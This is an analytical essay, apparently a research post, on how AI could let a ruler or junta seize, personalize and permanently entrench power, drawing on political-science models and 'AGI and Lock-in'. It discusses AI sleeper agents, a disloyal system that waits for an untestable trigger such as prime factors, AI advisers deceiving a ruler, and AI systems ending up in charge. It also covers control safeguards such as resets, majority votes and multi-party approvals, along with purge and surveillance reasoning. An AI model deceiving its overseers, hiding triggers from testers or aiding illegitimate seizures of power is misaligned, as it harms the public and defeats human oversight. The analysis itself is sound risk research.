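Before a ruler could rely on an army of machines, he would have to replace his human one, which is an extreme kind of purge. In Sudduth's model, rivals tolerate a purge when waiting leaves them no weaker than they are today. Officers who expect machines to replace all of them within three years also expect their chance of a successful coup to fall almost to zero, so even a 20% chance today might look better than waiting. The ruler could promise them generous pensions, but Svolik points out that dictatorships have no independent authority that can enforce agreements between a ruler and his allies, so once the officers could no longer threaten him, they would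 have only his word that he would keep paying.

The ruler might avoid provoking his rivals by automating slowly, presenting the machines as help for human units, or starting during a war, when a coup is less attractive. The weeks after he seizes power, when his rivals are disorganised, might also be a good time to start if the machines already exist. If factories still have to build them, his rivals could regroup before the machines are ready.

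The order in which jobs can be automated makes this harder for a new ruler. AI can already do some of the work of analysts, clerks and propagandists, but robots are not close to replacing infantry. A ruler who adopted AI early would automate his ministries while still relying on human soldiers to protect him. That would weaken officials who might refuse illegal orders, and AI could help him watch his officers for plots. But he would still depend on those officers, and in Svolik's data insiders brought down most of the rulers who fell.

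### Who controls the instructions

A ruler with a fully automated army would no longer need soldiers, but would still need people who can change what the machines do. These people would train and test each new version of the software, approve updates and issue the credentials needed to give orders. If a few engineers held these powers, the ruler would depend on them for protection, as earlier rulers depended on soldiers.

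The engineers who could update a ruler's military machines would be far fewer than the officers in an army, so the ruler could pay them well and watch them closely. But each would be more dangerous than a disloyal colonel, who has to persuade other colonels to join him, because an engineer who can update every machine could turn the whole force against the ruler at once. The ruler would then have no other units to call on unless he had kept some outside that update system.

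The ruler could require several people to approve any change to the machines, as some organisations do for large payments. That would make secret changes harder, but the approvers could also block changes he wanted. He could keep the only credentials himself, but then an illness, a theft or a lost key might leave the force without a commander. Or he could forbid all updates, which would stop anyone from subverting the machines through an update but would also leave newly discovered weaknesses unrepaired while foreign armies kept improving.

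These choices closely resemble older forms of coup-proofing. As one safeguard against coups, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers. A dictator could do the same to protect himself. His forces would then be harder to command as one army, as they are for a ruler who keeps a presidential guard to rival the regular army. He would also have to make sure that the suppliers didn't combine against him.

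A new ruler's technical ignorance makes it harder to secure power. Few heads of state could inspect a large AI model and tell whom it would obey in a crisis. A ruler who took power with AI systems someone else built would have to trust the builder, or ask other experts and other AI systems to check the work. If the builder had secretly made the systems loyal to himself, the ruler might learn about it only when the two fell out.

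The head of an AI company who seized power would have less to fear on this point, because he might already control the training process. He would still need a person or a system to check whether his instructions had worked.

### Jobs that keep the machines running

Even after machines can replace soldiers and officials, the machines will probably still need human mechanics, power workers and chip makers for some time. Any of these groups could hurt the ruler by refusing to work, but how soon the harm is felt depends on the job.

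Electricity is the new ruler's most urgent need. Data centres stop if both the grid and their backup supplies fail, and robots stop when their batteries run down, so power workers could do a great deal of harm within days. But a power station has a small staff in a known place, and armed machines could surround it. The guards wouldn't need to know how to run the station, because they could threaten the staff who do. An open strike would be very dangerous for the workers, though they might get away with delays and false reports of faults.

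Maintenance workers would have to stay on strike for longer. As an illustration, if 5% of the working robots broke down each month and nobody repaired them, 54% of the force would still be working after a year. During that year the ruler could train replacements, take parts from broken machines or develop robots that repair others. Maintenance workers would have the most influence in a crisis that was already wearing out equipment, such as a civil war.

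A shortage of chips would take longer still to matter, since existing chips keep working for years. The ruler would gradually fall behind states that could still buy or make new chips. But he might be unable to threaten the workers who make them, because the supply chain for advanced chips currently runs through several countries. Those countries' governments could refuse to sell to him even if everyone in his own country obeyed.

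Automation would also make each remaining group smaller. A small group can agree on a plan more easily than an army can, but the ruler can also monitor it more easily and buy its loyalty for less. These workers' ability to restrain him would depend largely on when robots could replace them. If robots could fight years before they could maintain power stations, human workers could still stop him during those years. If robots gained both abilities at the same time, workers might lose their leverage before they had a reason to use it.

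### Whether the machines would obey

The case for replacing human guards with AI systems assumes that the systems will do what their operators tell them. Developers can't yet guarantee that, even though they control the training of their models and have strong commercial reasons to make them work as intended. A ruler who took over such systems from someone else would probably know less about them than their developers do. Forethought urges developers to make their models follow the written rules for their behaviour more closely, and to have several independent groups look for failures.

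An AI system that breaks a rule because it is trying too hard to finish a task is not plotting against the ruler, and it might still defend him in a coup. Yet he could not comfortably arm it, since a force that exceeds its orders might start a war or kill someone he needs. A system that deliberately deceived him would be worse. Forethought notes that researchers have already produced proof-of-concept AI "sleeper agents", which hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. Those demonstrations show that a system can behave this way, but not how often systems would develop hidden goals without anyone intending it.

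Human soldiers also disobey, so a ruler might reasonably accept machines that are imperfect but more dependable. But disobedience in a human army is often scattered. One regiment mutinies while another stays in barracks, and each officer hesitates because he doesn't know what his colleagues will do. Copies of the same AI model would probably respond to the same situation in much the same way. If one had a reason to turn on the ruler, many others would have the same reason, and each could expect the rest to act, so uncertainty about what others will do would protect the ruler much less than it often does with human soldiers.

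Disloyal AI would therefore recreate the guardianship dilemma, perhaps in a worse form. The machines would be strong enough to protect the ruler but also to remove him, and he might have no human army left to use against them.

McMahon and Slantchev's point about information also applies to a ruler who relies on AI systems to collect and analyse intelligence and advise him on it. Most of what he knew about threats would come from those systems. If they had aims of their own, they could exaggerate a foreign danger to obtain more weapons, or hide that a danger had passed. The usual rewards might not work on them. A ruler can give a general land and privileges, but it is unclear what he could offer a machine that would make it prefer his rule to its own.

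Better alignment, which would protect everyone from rogue AI, could also remove this version of the dilemma for the ruler. If developers could make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they chose, the ruler could have AI guards that had no goal of replacing him and never withheld information from him. Forethought stresses that solving alignment would not prevent AI-enabled coups, because developers could align a system with one person instead of with the good of society.

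That reply is convincing only if the ruler can tell that the alignment has worked. He would have to rely on the people who did the work or on AI systems he already trusted, which somebody would also have to check. Even if the alignment worked, the engineers could still threaten him, since a machine that follows its instructions perfectly will keep following them after somebody else changes them. A ruler who doubted his machines would have reason to keep some human soldiers as a counterweight, and those soldiers would retain some of their old power over him.

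### Foreign states

A ruler who has subdued his country still faces the armies of other states. Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 leaders in Svolik's count, but it matters more once a ruler has dealt with his allies. Svolik argues that rulers who have monopolised power seldom fall to their inner circle. A stroke ended Stalin's rule, a popular uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's, and a foreign occupier ended Saddam Hussein's. In the best case for an AI-backed ruler, neither insiders nor the public could remove him. Excluding the falls they caused leaves 36, and foreign intervention accounts for 16 of those, or nearly half.

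How often foreign governments have intervened against past dictators may not predict how they would treat such a ruler. They have tolerated many dictators who threatened only their own people. A dictator whose machine army was growing quickly might alarm them much more, especially if they expected him to become too strong to stop. But the army might also deter them from attacking.

Foreign governments could harm the new ruler without invading. They could withhold chips, search for flaws in his military software, or offer money and asylum to an engineer who can approve updates to it. The threat of war would also limit how far he could protect himself at home. Banning updates, or dividing his forces among systems that could not work together, would make him safer from his own engineers but weaker against a foreign army. To keep up with a rival state, he would have to continue letting some person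 or AI system improve his machines.

A new ruler who seized the country that leads in AI might eventually control other countries too. Until then, a coalition of them might be able to defeat him and reverse the seizure, even if nobody in his own country could.

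## How power passes from the group that seized it to one person

Few people seize a state alone. A coup succeeds only if much of the officer corps goes along with it, and a party that intends to end free elections usually has to win one first. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) studied 280 authoritarian regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010 and found that a typical regime starts out fairly collegial, but its first leader then quickly gathers power at his colleagues' expense.

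Holding power takes fewer people than seizing it. Once a new government controls the police, the courts and the tax office, the ruler can do without some of the people who put him in power, and he can keep their share of the money and posts. He also has strong reasons to secure his position. Geddes and colleagues found that a fifth of dictators are imprisoned or killed within a year of losing office, and another fifth flee abroad to avoid prison or death.

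Plotters who foresee that a leader could turn on them sometimes choose one who looks harmless. In Malawi, young nationalists invited Hastings Banda, a doctor who had worked abroad for more than twenty years, because they assumed he had no lasting political ambitions. He forced them into exile and ruled for more than thirty years. The junior officers who seized power in Benin in 1972 asked Major Mathieu Kérékou to lead them. Within three years he had excluded them from government, jailed several and apparently killed one.

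Both men were weak when they took office, but a head of state gains advantages over his colleagues almost at once. He has first access to public money, can appoint officials, and receives the reports of every security service. His allies can only accept or refuse what he offers, and many accept a small share because refusing may mean losing everything.

### Svolik's model of power-sharing

The only real way a ruler's allies can punish him is to remove him, and those who try and fail can expect prison, exile or death. Svolik builds a model of personalization on that fact in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. The ruler uses his position to take more power from his allies, and they try to deter him by threatening a coup. Each gain they fail to punish leaves him stronger for the next attempt. A dictatorship is contested while the allies can still make a credible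 threat to rebel, and established once they can't and the ruler no longer has to share power with them.

A simplified version with invented figures shows why a ruler does better to take power in small steps. Suppose a successful rebellion is worth 100 to the allies and a failed one costs them 100. If r is the chance of success, rebelling is worth

100r − 100(1 − r) = 200r − 100

At first the ruler gives his allies a share worth 50, and a rebellion would have a 70% chance of success. Rebelling is worth 40 to them, so they don't rebel. If he cut their share to 5 in one move, they would. Instead he cuts it to 45 by putting a friend in charge of the security police. The allies still prefer 45 to 40, but once the friend has settled in, a rebellion has only a 60% chance of success and is worth 20. The ruler can now cut their share to 25. If that step lowers their chance to 50%, rebelling is worth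 nothing, and he can safely cut their share to 5.

Allies who knew that a ruler would take all the power would rebel at the start, when their chances were best. But a ruler's first moves can look like ordinary government, such as a reshuffle or a new agency. Each ally would also prefer that somebody else act, because all of them benefit if the ruler is restrained but only those who act risk execution. Many powerful allies in the government may therefore restrain a ruler less than they seem to.

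Formal institutions can help the allies. If a ruling committee meets every month, its members all get the same warning at the same time when a meeting is cancelled, and they have a reason to act together. However, Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such bodies keep power shared only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Once they lose that ability, the ruler can ignore the committee or fill it with his friends.

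### Measuring personal rule

Geddes and colleagues score every regime in every year from 0 to 1, with higher scores where the leader has taken more power from his colleagues. They use eight signs of this:

- He personally controls the internal security police.
- He has created a paramilitary force outside the army's chain of command.
- He decides who sits on the ruling party's executive committee.
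- That committee merely approves his decisions.
- He controls appointments to high office.
- He or a close ally has founded a new ruling party.
- He promotes officers for personal loyalty or because they belong to his own group.
- He imprisons or kills other officers without a fair trial.

A statistical model combines the eight answers into one score, as similar models do for exam questions of different difficulty. The scores are yearly, so they can show power moving from the group to the leader or back. China's score rose modestly under Mao Zedong in the 1950s, fell after the Great Leap Forward failed, rose steeply during the Cultural Revolution and fell again as his health failed.

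The first leader of a regime gains more personal power than later leaders do. Geddes and colleagues compared each leader's score with his own starting point and found that first leaders' scores rose by almost 0.09 in their first three years, while later leaders' scores rose by less than 0.02. They suggest this is because the first leader's colleagues, though experienced soldiers or party activists, have not yet learned how to bargain inside a dictatorship.

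The unity of the group also affects how much power its leader can take for himself. About 41% of first leaders increased their personal power in their first three years. The figure was 32% for those who had to deal with a party founded to fight elections or an insurgency before the seizure, and 47% for the rest. It was 54% for those backed by a badly divided army and 38% for other first leaders. A united party or officer corps can bargain with the ruler collectively. If his supporters are divided, he can make a separate deal with each faction and let them compete for his favour. Islam Karimov, who ruled Uzbekistan after independence, began by sharing out offices among several powerful clans. He later took back much of the influence this gave them, but they continued to support him because they trusted him more than they trusted each other.

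These measures of unity are rough. Geddes and colleagues could not observe divisions inside armies directly, so they treated an army as divided if a coup had made a major or someone more junior head of the regime, reasoning that a united army would have insisted on a senior officer. They also treated a successful popular uprising as a sign of division. These measures identify the most divided armies but can't distinguish fully united armies from moderately divided ones.

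Leaders who gain personal power early tend to keep it. Among first leaders who stayed in office for at least three years, those with high scores for personal power in that period lasted 14.7 years on average, compared with 7.8 years for those with low scores. This may be partly because rulers who were already secure could take more power without being punished.

### What personal rule does to a regime

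Personalization makes some regimes more secure and others less. Military regimes in which officers share power tend to be short-lived, because several members of the government command troops who could remove the leader. Geddes and colleagues estimate that military regimes with the lowest personalization scores are almost 5% more likely to fall in a given year than civilian regimes, while military regimes with the highest scores are less likely to fall than civilian ones. When a ruler has built his own security forces and replaced some of his military supporters with civilians, fewer of his colleagues can overthrow him.

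In regimes led by an established party, personalization has the opposite effect. Those with low personalization scores are 9% less likely to fall in a given year than regimes without such a party, but those with high scores have no advantage. (Both estimates come from a linear model, so they are best read as percentage points.) A party with working rules can settle disputes and replace its leader, but a personal ruler undermines those rules to protect himself. He also removes the most capable politicians and officers, which makes it harder for anyone to hold the regime together after him.

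Geddes and colleagues do not claim that personalization causes these differences, because rulers decide how much power to take partly by judging their own prospects. The difference between military and party regimes is more informative, because both categories describe the group as it was before it took power.

Personal rule also affects how regimes end. In *Why Dictatorships Fall*, a chapter of the same book, Geddes and colleagues report that military juntas usually negotiate a peaceful handover to democracy. Collegial civilian regimes do so less often, and personal rulers often fight to the end. Democracy is less likely to follow when opponents have to remove a dictator by force. A group that lets one member take over may therefore give up its best chance of a safe retirement as well as its power.

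### When a purge is worth the risk

A ruler who wants to free himself from his allies has to remove some of them or take away their power. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga, 2013) describes a purge as risking a coup now to make one less likely later.

Suppose that removing one powerful ally is worth 10 to the ruler, and that a failed attempt costs him 100 because the ally's friends overthrow him. If p is the chance that they stop him, the purge is worthwhile when

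10 × (1 − p) > 100 × p, or equivalently p < 10/110

The ruler therefore goes ahead if the chance of being stopped is below about 9%, or roughly one in ten.

To stop the ruler from purging an ally, the other allies must learn of the purge in time, act together and win. If the chances of these steps are 60%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the previous steps succeed, the chance p that they stop him is 15%, and he leaves the ally alone. AI could reduce p in two ways. First, it could compare the calls, journeys and payments of every senior official, so that the ruler could arrest the organisers of resistance early. If that halved the chance of the allies acting together, p would fall to 7.5% and he would go ahead. Second, machines loyal to the ruler could replace most of the troops that the allies command. If that cut the allies' chance of winning from 50% to 10%, it alone would reduce p to 3%. Both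 changes together would reduce p to 1.5%.

AI could also make a purge worthwhile without making it any safer. When a ruler removes a capable minister, he loses the minister's work. If an AI system could do that work equally well, the gain from the purge might rise from 10 to 20, and the ruler would accept any risk below about 17%, including the original 15%.

A ruler who wants to depend on nobody may have to purge his allies many times. If they had a 9% chance of stopping him each time, they would have a 61% chance of stopping him at least once in ten purges. At 1.5% each time, they would have a 14% chance. These figures assume a constant risk, but in Svolik's model the risk falls as the ruler grows stronger. Baturo and Olar note that dictators may also reach the same end without a dramatic confrontation, by dismissing powerful allies gradually.

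Monitoring is easier to automate than soldiering, but it could backfire. Suppose a system monitors 200 senior officials, two of whom are plotting against the ruler. If it detects 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 5% of loyal officials, it will probably flag both plotters, but also about ten innocent people. A ruler who arrested everyone flagged would show the remaining officials that loyalty didn't protect them. They might then decide that a coup was safer than staying loyal, and plan it in person, away from their phones.

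### Whether AI would speed up personalization

The first argument that AI would help one person take power from the group that seized it is that he could more easily do without his allies. Rulers have long diluted the power of armed colleagues by promoting people who depend on the ruler. In 1974 Kérékou began building a party in Benin to counterbalance his divided army, and he made six close friends its politburo. He kept control until 1990, but he had to give the party's leaders posts and some influence. A ruler with loyal AI systems could use them to counterbalance his allies without sharing anything.

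AI could also concentrate control from the first day. In a human junta, power starts divided because each general has his own troops, who know him and may follow him against the others. A force of machines might instead have a single administrator account, and whoever held it could shut out the rest of the junta within minutes. One person might reach this position without any plot. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of its best systems, citing reasons such as productivity.

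AI might also reduce the drawbacks of personal rule for the ruler. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators are almost always badly informed and badly served. That gives a ruler some reason to keep able colleagues, even though they could become rivals. If AI systems could supply good advice and honest reports, and he could trust those systems, he would have less reason to keep such colleagues.

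But the ruler's allies may have AI too. The interior minister might control the police systems and a general the combat robots, and both could use AI to look for signs that the ruler was about to move against them. It isn't obvious whether this would lead to power-sharing or fighting. A ruler gains little by sharing power with allies who can't stop their own subordinates from rebelling. Before Kérékou, Benin's military rulers tried to satisfy every faction in the army by including its officers in government, but coups continued because, according to Geddes and colleagues, those officers couldn't stop others formally under their command from rebelling.

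Obedient machines could solve that problem. If a general's forces did only what he ordered, he could promise the ruler that none of them would rebel, and the ruler would only have to judge the general. A few leaders with separate forces of similar strength might then share power more reliably than a junta with human soldiers does. But the balance would be fragile, because a leader whose AI improved much faster than the others' might be able to disable their forces before they could respond.

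The group could also require several approvals for dangerous orders. Forethought recommends that governments let no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and plotters would have selfish reasons to adopt the same rule. For example, a five-member junta could set its machines to refuse to arrest any member unless three members agreed. The ruler would still need only two votes besides his own, and could win them by promising two colleagues the posts of the other two. Requiring everyone's agreement would prevent this, but any member could then block his own arrest, even if he was plotting a coup. Shared approvals would therefore work best in a group that was already united, and such groups have also been better at restraining their leaders in the past.

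A more radical possibility is that AI could enforce the bargain itself, since a dictatorship has no independent authority that can. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers several goals for a lasting AI institution, including always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. Developers could first test the systems in simulated crises. Such systems could defend a junta's agreement even after its members had become too weak to rebel, which no committee or party could do in Boix and Svolik's theory. But the members would have to agree on the arrangement before any of them gained an advantage over the others, and they would have to trust whoever trained and updated the systems.

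AI could therefore speed up personalization or slow it down, depending largely on who controls the systems when the group takes power. It seems more likely to speed it up, because dividing control securely takes careful technical work and honest negotiation, while plotters have to act quickly and in secret. Historically, early gains have also tended to last, which suggests that if the group gave one member sole control, it would struggle to take it back.

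### Evidence that would decide the question

The historical data cannot settle this, because they end in 2010 and no ruler has yet replaced an army with machines. The most useful early evidence would show whether one official acting alone can command, retrain or shut down a state's military AI, and whether anyone else could stop him in practice. Written rules would be weak evidence if the same official could change them.

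As more governments adopt AI, researchers could check whether new rulers who use it to watch their own allies gain power faster than the historical average of 0.09 points in three years. They would need to compare groups that were equally united at the start. They would also need to check whether the surveillance came before the ruler's dominance, since a ruler who already dominates his colleagues can more easily monitor them. The index would need another item, because a ruler with sole control of the AI might see no need to interfere with army promotions or the party committee, and his score could stay misleadingly low.

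Developers could test part of this argument by building a system that enforces an agreement among five people, then asking skilled attackers to play a member who wants to arrest the others. The attackers should be allowed to forge approvals, give misleading orders and try to retrain the system. If it still refused to help with the arrests, allies would have some reason to believe that AI could protect them. If a single administrator could always remove the agreement's rules from the system, the agreement would protect the allies only while they could still overthrow him.

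## How rule could be made permanent

Even after a ruler has dealt with every living rival, his rule could end with his death or be undone by his successors or by enemies not yet born. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution built on AGI could survive all of these threats. They try to show that none of the four things that destabilised states in the past need threaten such an institution. If they are right, the failure of every past attempt at permanent rule is only weak evidence that future attempts would fail.

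### What has ended past regimes

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a state without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A state with AGI would still face this danger, because foreign states could have AGI too. The danger would disappear only if one institution governed the whole world, or was so strong that no coalition could attack it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one. They add that the technology to run one is recent, so the absence of one in the past is weak evidence about the future.

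The second problem is that a ruler will die, and his successor may reverse his policies. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let people in China resume fairly normal lives and began to move the country towards a market economy. AGI could help a ruler avoid this either by speeding up medical research until doctors could stop ageing, or by governing on his behalf after he died. Even if he stopped ageing, he could still die in an accident or be assassinated. An AI successor would avoid these risks if copies of it existed in many places, but it would need to have his goals and keep them.

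New technologies can change which values succeed. Farming allowed larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchies and probably made people more willing to accept them. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would end once people had invented every major technology, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution could be secure against these changes sooner. A new technology usually changes who rules when the competing groups start out fairly equal. If one coalition already had as many loyal AI workers as it wanted, a small faction with a better invention would be very unlikely to overtake it. This assumes that AI systems work about equally well whatever goals they serve. If some goals made them much more productive, groups with those goals could still gain power.

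Some rebellions succeed because the regime's own supporters join them or let them happen, as the Romanian army did in 1989. Others would have to defeat forces that stayed loyal. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that shared the ruler's goals would prevent the first kind, and an overwhelming advantage in force would defeat the second. This would work only if the AI systems obeyed and nobody else could change their instructions.

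### Whether death or rivals matter more

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known case that succession decides how long totalitarian rule lasts. In extracts published by Econlib (2005) and reprinted in his newsletter as *What the Future Holds*, he asks whether such regimes fell quickly because of their nature or because the world was lucky. If it was luck, future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

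Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it. While freer and richer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what they see abroad may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan therefore considers anything that solves the problem of succession the main technological danger. He considers movement towards world government the main political danger, because it could leave no other countries to compare the regime with.

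AI could weaken the dilemma even without a world government. An AI successor could study foreign factories and weapons without envying the people who owned them. A ruler could also test it in thousands of simulated crises before trusting it with power, which Stalin could not do with Khrushchev.

A ruler's death may change less than Caplan thinks. *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article in the Journal of Democracy, reports that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were then 69 or older, and argues that their deaths would probably leave the systems they had built in place. This is compatible with Caplan's examples, since the Communist Party still governs China long after Mao's death. A successor may abandon many of a ruler's policies and beliefs while keeping the police, the party and the ban on opposition.

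Anders Sandberg's estimate that dictators would rule only four years longer without ageing seems to count against Caplan more directly. Sandberg used databases of political leaders and a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a characteristic such as age raises or lowers the chance of losing power at any given time. He found that without ageing, dictators' average time in power would rise from roughly 12 years to about 16. He does not appear to have published the analysis yet, so other researchers can't check which leaders he counted as dictators or how large the margin of error is.

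An average can also hide the few rulers who matter most for permanence. Suppose one dictator in fifty could hold power for 1,000 years if he didn't age. Those few would raise the average by about 20 years, five times the increase Sandberg estimated. No ruler in the data has lived much beyond a normal lifespan, so such rulers would be hard to detect with a model, and nobody knows how secure a 300-year-old dictator would be.

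A cure for ageing would also matter more to rulers who were already secure against their rivals, and dictators may be becoming more secure. According to Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo, their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He examines several possible explanations, including that dictators live longer and that they have become better at staying in power.

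### Storing a goal without losing any of it

Founders of states and religions have long tried to bind their successors with written texts. These texts can last for centuries, but later readers can't ask the founders how to apply them to new situations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the Bible's authors didn't write down enough of their views for anyone now to find out what they would have thought about moral problems that new technologies create.

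A digital mind could preserve much more of a ruler's thinking than a written text could. He could have an AI system study his views for years and question him about difficult cases, then store it so that later officials could ask it what he would have wanted. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer (whole-brain emulation), he could store a copy of himself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that constitutions and scriptures helped institutions survive partly because people could copy them unchanged, and that AI supporters could be much easier to keep permanently loyal than human ones.

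Computers occasionally make errors, and over millions of years even rare ones would add up. The simplest protection is to store each piece of data several times and use the version most copies agree on. The chance that random damage changes the majority then falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. More efficient error-correcting codes can make errors as rare as desired while increasing storage by only a fixed proportion.

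Calculations need protection as well, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A computer can split a long calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. If w is the number of operations in the original calculation, the protected version needs a number proportional to

w × log(w)

The extra cost therefore grows slowly. Going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles the amount of duplication that each operation needs.

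These methods work when errors are independent, meaning that one error does not make another more likely. A meteorite could destroy every copy in a computer at once, so the institution would also need copies in many other places to replace any that were lost.

Only a global disaster could then destroy them all. Toby Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. If the chance per century stayed the same for a million years, the total chance would be about 63%, so an institution would have to be much hardier than humanity to last for millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who cite this estimate, argue that an AI civilisation would be. Asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions threaten humans mainly because dust could block the sun and kill the plants humans depend on. Machines could run on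 nuclear power or stored energy, and biological diseases would not harm them.

### Keeping AI systems loyal to it

A stored goal is useless to a ruler unless the AI systems that run his government pursue it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure this, but they argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It could use AI of roughly human ability instead of superintelligence. It could also use slow and expensive safety methods, because it could stop anyone else from using faster but less reliable AI. And it might accept systems that only roughly shared its goals, since one imperfect handover of power could still be better for the ruler than one every generation. The three expect that if developers never solved the problem, AI systems with their own goals would probably end up in charge, and human politics would not continue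 as before.

Even a system that began with the right goals might lose them. Error correction makes sure that a computer follows its program, but a system could follow its program exactly and still change its goals, because it has to keep learning about the world. The meaning of its goals could also shift. A system ordered to protect a country's citizens might one day have to decide whether digital copies of people count as citizens.

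How serious drift is depends on how developers build the AI systems. A reader of the paper pointed out that if a system kept its goals separate from everything else it knew, an institution could store the goals securely and wouldn't need elaborate safeguards. One of the paper's authors agreed that most of the discussion of drift would then be unnecessary. The safeguards are for systems more like humans, whose values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. Today's large language models look closer to humans in this respect, because training stores their knowledge and behavioral tendencies in the same huge set of numbers.

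The main safeguard is to reset systems often. The institution could return a machine that does routine work to a tested version before it changed much. For an important new decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI and tell that copy only what it needed to know. AIs that do research and engineering would be harder to reset, since their work can take years and depends on what they have learned. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject could supervise them and approve each new design before anyone used it.

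Supervisors could also test systems in simulated crises, but a disloyal system might behave well until it received a signal that the testers couldn't fake. For example, it might wait for somebody to show it the two prime factors of a particular very large number. The system could easily check them by multiplying them together, but finding them from the number alone can be practically impossible, so the testers couldn't include them in a simulation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising a system more closely whenever it meets something unprecedented, and using tools that read its internal workings for signs of bad intentions.

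If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could ban it. It could even halt philosophy and technological progress, so that the systems never had to apply their original goals to anything new. That would make drift much easier to prevent, but a society that stopped progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable. A ruler with foreign rivals could hardly do this safely, since the rivals would keep improving their weapons.

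### How far majority votes can help

Resetting a system does not stop it from making a mistake on its first try. The institution could therefore put the same question to several copies and follow the majority. Suppose each copy gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is wrong when any two err and the third doesn't, or when all three err:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

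With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about 0.001%. Seven copies would reduce it to about 0.00003%.

Copies of the same AI have the same weaknesses, though. Suppose that on 0.1% of questions a shared flaw makes every copy give the same wrong answer. Three copies would be wrong about 0.13% of the time and five copies about 0.101%, but even a million copies would still be wrong 0.1% of the time.

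This would matter a great deal over a long period. If an institution made 1,000 important decisions, five copies with independent errors would have about a 1% chance of getting at least one wrong. With the shared flaw, the chance would be about 64%. (This assumes that each decision separately has a 0.1% chance of triggering the flaw. If there were instead a 0.1% chance that the design contained a serious flaw at all, the risk from it would not grow with the number of decisions.)

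Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend giving the copies different experiences and showing them the evidence in different orders. That would help with mistakes that depend on how a copy learned about a case, but not with a flaw in the original system. Systems built to different designs would share fewer flaws, but they might also understand the ruler's goals differently, and a vote among them could then change the goals it was supposed to protect.

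One wrong decision need not end the regime, because the institution could notice the mistake, change its systems and carry on. The most dangerous mistakes would be those that impaired its ability to correct itself, such as approving a corrupted version of the AI and resetting every later copy to it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise that one central authority on what the goal means could be a single point of failure, and suggest having several authorities that settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

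### Dominance over every possible rival

The safeguards above deal with failures inside the institution. When considering outside threats, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power and can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs. Because AI systems would do all the essential work, opponents could harm the institution only by attacking it, and it could watch them closely enough to stop them.

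As an extreme example, the institution could assign one AI system to watch each person constantly. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain, so watching one person for a year would have cost about $88,000, several times what the average person earns. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After another decade at those rates, the cost would be between $300 and $15,000 a year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect AGI to make society much richer. They conclude that the institution could afford such surveillance, though it probably wouldn't need so much.

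To make its rule permanent, a regime might only need to stop others from having weapons powerful enough to destroy it everywhere, building a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control, where they might grow strong enough to return and attack. If its AI supporters were truly loyal, it could let people criticise it freely, since critics would have no means of removing it. It could even let people vote to change its policies.

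Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see cybersecurity as the main uncertainty here. A single attack might do much more damage to a world run from one centre than to one where many governments ran separate systems. Keeping copies of the software in a thousand places would protect it from earthquakes, but a hacker who found one weakness might be able to exploit it in every copy.

Their strongest conclusion is that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A dictator with firm control of only one country would not meet that condition. The argument supports a high chance of entrenchment once a ruler has consolidated power over the whole world, but it doesn't cover how he could do that.

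### How confident they are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the arguments about storing goals and defending a dominant institution as solid. They are less sure that developers could build AI systems with the right goals and keep those goals from drifting. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show they have found every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

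They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could last that long without any progress. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel, and the society might meet aliens or unknown physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society that stable is more likely than not to be possible, and even on a cautious view they put the chance at 20% or more.

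These are judgements about what is feasible, not what is likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't claim that such an institution would be possible as soon as AGI exists, since the stabilising technology might take longer to develop. They also accept that almost nobody may want an institution that its founders couldn't later change. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, does estimate the likelihood in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Its highly simplified calculation, which it calls very uncertain, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. That estimate is compatible with everything in *AGI and Lock-in*.

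### Would the institution decay?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that living forever would keep anyone's values the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that cities, firms and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it tends to "rot", becoming harder to change and less useful until somebody replaces it.

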